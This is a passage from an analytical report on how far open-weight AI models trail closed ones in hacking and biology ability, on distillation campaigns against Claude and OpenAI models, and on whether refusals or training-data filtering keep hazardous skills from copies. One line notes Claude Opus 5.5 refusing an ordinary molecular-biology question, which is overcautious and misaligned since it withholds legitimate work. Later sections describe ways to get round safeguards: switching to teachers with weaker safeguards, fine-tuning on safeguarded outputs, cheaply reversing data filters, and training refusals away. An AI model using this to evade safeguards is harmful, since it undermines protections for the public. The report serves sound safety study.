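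CAISI puts all models on one scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ*i* − δ*j*)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. Hard tasks provide more information about strong models than easy tasks do. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%.

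Both institutes then tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and whose weights were due to follow within two weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target machine.

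The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4%, and the leading American models 76.2% on average. The difference was clearest at the last stage, full code execution, which the leading models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 on none.

The joint test shows a gap in scores but does not give the lag in months. CAISI had run the same benchmark two weeks earlier, and GPT-5.5, an April model, scored 40.7% in that run. The two runs are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in the earlier one. Even so, they suggest that Kimi K3 was still below GPT-5.5's level at exploit-building in late July, which would put its lag on this skill at more than three months.

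On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work. How long only closed models had this capability depends on whether it means completing the attack once or doing so reliably. The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones, because it contains a deliberate route for the attacker, has no defenders, and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm.

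In June 2026, Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits. By October, the best open-weight model on this index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its score matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, a lag at the upper end of AISI's range from July. A longer lag than on AISI's broad mix of short tasks is roughly what one would expect, because the index mostly measures exploit building, where the joint test found Kimi K3 weakest.

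### Biology

Almost no comparable figures exist for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, which reflects its safeguards and doesn't show how far it lags in ability.

GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Nearly every strong model now scores above 90%, so the test can't distinguish between them, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work.

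*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal trial closer to real research. An expert in molecular biology asked several models to investigate how one chemical method removes human DNA from clinical samples, then graded their reports. Kimi K3 at its highest effort and DeepSeek V4 Pro both got 85%, and Claude Opus 5 got 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question with one grader can't show that open-weight models have caught up, but the result would be surprising if they were years behind on ordinary research questions.

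Specialists test closed models thoroughly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for instance, covers several versions of one OpenAI model, including one with every biological safeguard removed. Measuring the lag in biology would require repeating the same tests on open-weight models over time. Until someone publishes such results, the hacking figures are the nearest substitute, but there is no good reason to assume that the two fields have the same lag. A developer can practise exploits against real software and get an immediate, automatic result, whereas a laboratory procedure takes much longer to check.

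### Why the figures disagree

| Measurement | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, all levels since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, each day of 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict definition |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
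| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long network attack | Almost 7 months for the better model |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index, mostly exploits | 6–7 months |

The measured gap between Kimi K3 and closed models varies by test. On Cloutier and colleagues' agent benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5, a closed model released about seven weeks before Kimi K3's weights. Raschka's index put it 95 days behind the frontier. On ExploitBench, it was well behind the leading models and completed no exploits.

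Developers can train towards a public benchmark, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. They can do this without training on the answers, by building practice environments that closely resemble the test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that leading Chinese developers concentrate on benchmarks slightly more than the American ones do, because they want to be seen as right behind the best closed models. Lambert adds that followers can later buy, at a steep discount, the environments and data that the leading American companies paid for.

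GLM-5.2's results fit this suspicion. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5, compared with 36 on PortBench. Part of that contrast may come from difficulty, since there is less room for a gap when every model scores above 70%. But a difference in difficulty would not explain why Z.ai's own ranking was wrong.

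Lambert also thinks it is naive to attribute these models' success entirely to benchmarks. They are far behind on some unfamiliar tests but surprisingly strong on many others. In use, they perform worse on very long texts and need restarting more often.

The private tests also have problems, most of which make the lag look longer. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the supposedly private benchmarks. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model will reach a given score early by luck. The 8 to 10 months measured on private tests is therefore probably a little too long, while the 4 to 6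 months on public tests is too short. For a task that nobody has trained models to do, 6 to 8 months seems a fair estimate of the lag in mid-2026.

Weak elicitation also exaggerates the lag. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best with suitable prompts, tools and settings. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and believes it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai in its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. A criminal group that spends weeks adapting one open-weight model will probably get more out of it than a laboratory that tests dozens.

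Nearly all these measurements count from a closed model's release, which leaves out the time its developer already had the capability. Counting from the end of training would lengthen the lag by 218 days for GPT-4, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that it would add 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026.

Whether those months should count depends on the purpose. They count when measuring how long only one company has a capability. They give little help to a hospital or software firm that needs to prepare but cannot use the model and may not know it exists. A partner in a scheme like Project Glasswing can use some of those months, because it can start preparing when it gets access, which may be long before the general release.

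Open models lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven behind on the network attack. A small difference in accuracy per step can have a large effect over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes three steps in 94% of attempts and 32 steps in 52%. At 95% per step, the figures are 86% and 19%. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. A benchmark of short questions therefore understates how long closed models remain the only ones able to carry out a whole attack unaided. It is a better guide to how soon an open-weight model can help a skilled attacker with one difficult step.

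Finally, the open-weight lag depends on whether a few companies are willing to publish their weights, as well as on what developers are able to build. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and the other Chinese developers had not released their weights, the measured lag would have been about six months, even though developers would have known how to build the same models.

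Companies do change their decisions about whether to publish their models. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when it was level with the best closed models, but Epoch AI's data list its 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through an interface. Alibaba publishes many of its models and has kept others closed. The lag between closed and open models could grow by months if a few companies stopped publishing, or disappear immediately if one leading company started.

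### What an average cannot predict about a jump

An average lag is most useful when ability rises steadily, but Mythos Preview was a sudden jump, about seven months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. On AISI's figures, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind at the time. At their old pace, they would have needed another seven months to make up for the jump, or 11 to 14 months in all, and would not have matched Mythos Preview until March 2027 at the earliest.

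The lead did not last as long as calculated. By September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described GLM-5.3 as an openly available model with similar exploit-building abilities. The calculation assumes that followers keep to the old trend, but they also learn from whatever caused the jump. Cloutier and colleagues describe the open-weight lag as moving in cycles. One laboratory finds something new and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. How long this takes depends on how hard that advance is to discover and copy, and averages from earlier advances are a poor guide to it. The next jump might come from a trick that rivals can guess within weeks, or from an enormous training run that no publisher of weights can afford for two years.

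Averages also don't show when a model becomes dangerous. Kimi K3 earned about a third of the available credit on ExploitBench without completing one exploit. Its overall score showed an eight-point gain over GLM-5.2 in about a month, but not how close the next open-weight model was to running its own code on a target. For a fixed capability, it is safer to test for it directly each time someone publishes a strong model, and to treat the average lag as a rough planning figure.

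## How much capability passes through a model's outputs

Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers, lets a follower copy part of an advance without working out how the first developer made it. The student is usually a pre-trained model that already handles language well and contains many facts. The teacher's answers add some facts but mostly train the student to use what it already has better.

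### What the student learns from

The student is trained to predict each token of the teacher's answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is close to zero when *q* is close to 1. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce this penalty over millions or billions of tokens. When the answers include the teacher's working, the student also learns to split a problem into parts, try a second method and check a result before giving it, which helps with problems the teacher was never given.

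A model's reasoning is more useful than its final answer to a lab trying to catch up, so developers try to protect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this reasoning as the model's internal record of a task, which can contain information missing from the answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training other models.

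"Distillation" originally meant a more demanding method, training the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible next tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "therefore" 30% and everything else 10%. Text-only training shows the student just one of these words, whereas the full probabilities cover all the alternatives at once. With full probabilities, the penalty is −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *v*. The average text-only penalty approaches the same sum over many sampled answers, so training on text has the same objective but provides less information per example. A developer can use the full probabilities when it distils its own model, but an outsider normally gets only text.

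### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each mathematics, programming or science question, and a program checked which were right. Each attempt was scored as (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation), where *r* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all 16 rewards. If four attempts are right and earn 1 point each, a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the model more likely to produce the attempts with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative scores.

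DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Over this training, the model's success rate on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to check its own work without being given examples of how to do so. Further training produced R1, which had more readable reasoning and gave better answers on other tasks.

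DeepSeek then distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (weights). The training data was 800,000 curated examples of R1's responses, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study of how to detect machine-written Chinese text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, puts this at about 4 billion tokens. A note in the essay describes the Qwen models as having access to R1's full probabilities, but the 800,000 examples were text, which an outsider could also collect.

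| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 20 times as many as the largest student. That student still scored within ten percentage points of R1 on every test.

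How much a small student loses depends on the test. The smallest student, which can run on a phone, kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, a collection of mostly easier competition problems, but only 36% on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A small model can evidently learn to set out a solution like its teacher, but it has less room for specialist knowledge and fails more often on long problems. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much capability survives distillation.

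DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA, below the distilled model of the same size on all three. At this size, training on a strong teacher's worked solutions took less compute than reinforcement learning and gave better results. But distillation requires someone to train the teacher first, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that further advances may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

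### A several-fold saving in compute

In an essay, Ho asks whether distillation and other shortcuts let companies with little compute keep up with companies that have ten times as much. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) combined.

Models distilled from R1 reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would have needed without distillation, and their MATH scores with at least 100 times less. Ho distrusts this estimate because it varies so much between benchmarks, and instead looks for models that kept about 95% of the original model's performance across a broad range of tasks.

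Evidence of that kind is thin. Olmo 3, a model from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. These examples measure savings in data and model size, which are hard to convert into savings in compute.

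From this, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Abilities get harder to transfer as the student model shrinks, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks and do less well elsewhere. Leading companies can withhold their best models from followers, and reasoning across many kinds of task still requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

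Even a fourfold saving would shorten the wait for a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget, since the price would then need to fall only by another factor of 2.5. The wait would drop from 12 months to about 5 if prices fall tenfold a year, and from 25 months to 10 if they fall threefold. The 5-month figure is probably too short, because the tenfold rate already includes some learning from stronger models.

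Ho's estimate also concerns broad ability, and the savings can be much larger for a follower that wants only one narrow skill. This seriously limits how well the estimate applies to a fixed capability such as exploit building, since the follower doesn't need to match the teacher in unrelated subjects. But the MATH result is also a poor guide to hacking. The solution to a competition problem fits in one short answer, whereas an attack on a network takes many steps, each of which depends on how the target responds.

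### The campaigns that developers have reported

In accusations published in February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns targeted reasoning in long tasks, tool use and programming, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

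These volumes were more than enough to be useful for distillation. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the amount that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

In a later letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned that the campaign would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. In September, Anthropic published higher figures and attributed campaigns to seven companies based in China, giving totals for five of them.

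| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic accuses MiniMax and SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It also says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models.

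The totals count exchanges, not training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The two companies saved at least some of those answers for training, but the exchanges also served paying users. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

In February, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to the House of Representatives. On 30 September, it disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which had begun by the first week of July. The operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence.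 In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was distilled from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common technique for compressing models and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the ministry's statement as *Ministry of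 Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and identifies it as the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations over Kimi K3.

The ministry is right that the practice is common. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This doesn't answer the specific charge that the companies used false accounts to take outputs from models they had no permission to use. Anthropic's account of these campaigns names particular models, dates and volumes. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and pushes for tighter limits on their chips, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

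### How much of the followers' progress this explains

Heavy use of Claude doesn't prove that the resulting models depend on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's wider AI sector. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation greatly improved student models with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also reports that distillation could advance dangerous abilities even when the exchanges barely touched on them, but it gives no figures for either finding. A convincing test would compare the same model trained with and without the teacher's outputs, but nobody has published one for a leading Chinese model.

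The short time that Claude Fable 5 was available limits how much of Kimi K3's capability it can explain. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that investigators allege Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June, but because of its suspension it had been available for under three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Its answers could have improved the last stages of training, but they could hardly have contributed much to pre-training, which takes weeks or months for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

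Pre-training also requires hardware, which a teacher model's outputs cannot replace. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the most advanced ones, and needs more of them for the larger Kimi K4, according to people who spoke to The Information.

Followers also learn just from seeing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. R1-Zero shows that trial and error can produce this kind of reasoning without anyone else's worked solutions. Ho gives an example from biology. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a model within seven months that scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

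Distillation better explains how quickly followers acquire good habits in reasoning, programming and tool use. The campaigns targeted these skills, and a few billion tokens improved the Qwen students greatly at them. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert attributed a large part of the followers' ability to keep pace to constant distillation from the best closed models, but expected distillation to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

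Training on a teacher's transcripts shows a student what to do only in situations the teacher reached. Halfway through a long task, the student may have made a mistake that the teacher never makes, and the transcripts contain little about how to recover from it. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own mistakes and the algorithm corrects them. The attempts have to come from the student, so its developer must pay for the compute to generate them and for the simulated tasks they require.

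Distillation can make the later reinforcement learning much easier. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they earn the same reward, and the algorithm gets no information about which was better. A student that has first imitated a strong teacher succeeds now and then, so the rewards differ and the algorithm can learn from them. The teacher can also do part of the preparation. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and later found Alibaba using it to help build practice environments and Zhipu using it to write tasks and tests. A follower that does its own reinforcement learning may therefore still depend a good deal on someone else's model.

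### What happens when the teacher is withheld

A student model keeps what it has learned from a teacher model after access to the teacher ends. The student's developer can still publish its weights, train it further and use it to train other models, but can no longer use the teacher to make the next advance.

In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that people in the industry expect progress to be slower without distillation, but it doesn't show how much slower.

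The restriction on Mythos Preview is closer to a test. Anthropic observed no attempts to distil it or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable 5, the most capable Claude model on general sale. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its researchers judged that another American company's leading model had weaker safeguards, so they switched to that model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers.

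GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, less than six months after Anthropic announced that model and without any known access to its outputs. This is strong evidence that withholding one model is not enough to stop others from copying what it can do. It is weaker evidence that developers who are behind no longer need to train on a stronger model's outputs, since Zhipu had found another model to learn from. Restricting a developer's best model prevents others from distilling its capabilities only while every comparable model is also restricted or has effective safeguards.

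If all the leading companies did this at once, followers would slow down, but it is hard to say by how much. Losing a fourfold saving in compute would delay the rival with a tenth of the leader's budget by 7 to 15 months. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts a smaller effect because distillation is "not a panacea" and changes to it will not decide the balance between open and closed models. That is plausible for general ability, because followers have their own engineers, chips and reinforcement learning. Losing every good teacher model could delay a follower longer when the skill is new, narrow and found in only a few closed models.

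## Whether refusals and data removal keep dangerous knowledge from copies

Closed models refuse many dangerous requests, so a company that trains a student on their answers collects few dangerous ones. This suggests a hopeful argument:

1. A student learns only what is in its teacher's answers.
2. A teacher that refuses dangerous requests never puts the hazardous part in an answer.
3. So the student lacks the hazardous capability.

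If the argument is sound, a leading company can sell a model with excellent general abilities without speeding up the spread of its most dangerous ones. Distillation would help open-weight models catch up sooner in ordinary programming but not in hacking.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 seemed to show that refusals can keep dangerous knowledge from copies. It was close to the best closed models at general work but completed none of the 41 exploits in the joint test by AISI and CAISI. The Decoder saw this gap as support for US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards block hacking requests, so training data taken from Fable would have included few good answers about hacking.

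### What a student can learn from harmless answers

A student model's pre-training text normally includes textbooks, scientific papers and published descriptions of software flaws, and the teacher model's refusals don't remove what the student learned from them. Distillation mostly trains the student to use knowledge it already has, so training on the teacher's harmless answers can also make the student better at using hazardous knowledge from pre-training.

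Skills can also carry over from one task to another. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained coding agents on artificial exercises in the smaller steps of programming, such as tracing which parts of a program depend on which. The exercises included no real bug reports to fix, yet they raised the base model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of such reports, by 25.4 percentage points. Building an exploit, like debugging, involves reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it failed, so transcripts of ordinary debugging are useful practice for it.

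This transfer is not automatic. The same exercises added only 7.9 points on a benchmark for writing tests and 5.1 on one for building software libraries. *Hybrid-Gym* also reports that agents trained only to fix bugs do not reliably improve at those other tasks. A student's gain probably depends on how many steps the harmless and hazardous tasks share.

The teacher will also answer some dangerous requests, because a filter strict enough to catch every attacker would block a lot of legitimate work. A hospital's security team and the people attacking it ask much the same questions. Suppose one in a thousand of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax had contained a dangerous request, and the filter had missed 1% of those. MiniMax would have collected 130 dangerous answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1, so 130 would do little to teach a broad skill, though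 a single answer could reveal a fact.

A copier can also choose a teacher that does not refuse. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. Open-weight models like Kimi K3 are weaker teachers than the best closed models, but nobody can cut off access to them.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning another model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers still gave it part of the capability that the safeguards were meant to withhold.

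### Removing hazardous text before training

Unlike the teacher's developer, the student's developer can delete hazardous text from the student's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this produces an open-weight model that still lacks the hazardous knowledge even when someone tampers with it.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from ordinary text and others from text without biology that might help someone make a weapon. A simple program searched every document for suspicious keywords and cleared more than 90% of the documents without further checks. For the most strictly filtered models, the researchers removed every document the program flagged, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. For the other filtered models, a small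 classifier re-examined the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their performance on general knowledge or common sense.

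The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the removed topics, more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

This resistance is strong compared with that of other safeguards, but it is cheap to overcome. The 305 million tokens amount to about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in compute. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a language model. Filtering therefore protects most when the text is hard to obtain.

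Removing dangerous information from the training data gives very little protection when the user can put that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, each with its abstract. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered data both did well. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made the models fail these questions even with the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the text.

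O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text with a search tool could read it without a model's help. That is reasonable if the user needs one fact. It is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many documents and applying them to a practical problem, because a strong model can help with that.

Their models were also tiny by current standards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. In the paper's largest models, the filter made training on medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient.

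Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. As model size increased, these models fell further behind those trained on unfiltered data when tested on viral proteins, but did about as well on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

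The cost of recovery also rose with model size, so larger models may be better protected. The $80 was about 0.4% of the cost of training the largest model, estimated with a standard rule of thumb for training compute. The same share of a $100 million training run would be about $400,000, enough to stop most individuals but not a state or a company. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested, and on one measure the share grew with model size, so the true figure could be much higher.

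Partial removal seems to achieve little, because a fact that appears in hundreds of documents remains after half of them are removed. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, it cut several collections of biology text roughly in half and filtered out the most hazardous material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The two did about equally well on biology when neither refused.

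### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit hacking ability by removing training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As post-training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general mid-training data (text used between pre-training and post-training) and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

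Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes this a rare direct comparison. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

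| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, or one-sixth. That fraction somewhat understates their effect, because points are harder to gain near 100%, and the cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks. Measured by the odds of success, as on CAISI's scale, the cuts prevented about 27% of the improvement, so most of it remained by either measure.

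There are two plausible reasons. Reading and debugging code is a large part of building exploits, and Moonshot deliberately kept that practice. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, so the weights still held whatever the model had learned from security text in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Because the two results differ in training stage as well as subject, they can't show on their own that filtering works for biology and fails for hacking.

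The new scores also weaken the case that Fable's refusals had a lasting effect on Moonshot's models. If those refusals explain why Kimi K3 was poor at building exploits in July, Moonshot had overcome the problem by October through its own reinforcement learning, perhaps with help from another teacher model.

According to Maier, Moonshot wanted only to keep its open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every publisher of open weights kept to that standard, each new hacking skill would be available only in safeguarded closed models for at least three months. But publishers are not obliged to do so, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so an attacker could use that instead.

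*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach by another developer, which kept collections of exploits, malware source code and attack techniques out of the training data, then added refusal training. The report rates the model's remaining hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded". Without scores for a version trained on the full data, we can't tell how much removing the data limited that ability.

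### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker could spend millions of dollars on compute but could not train such a model from scratch. A further stage of reinforcement learning easily brought the model's refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability.

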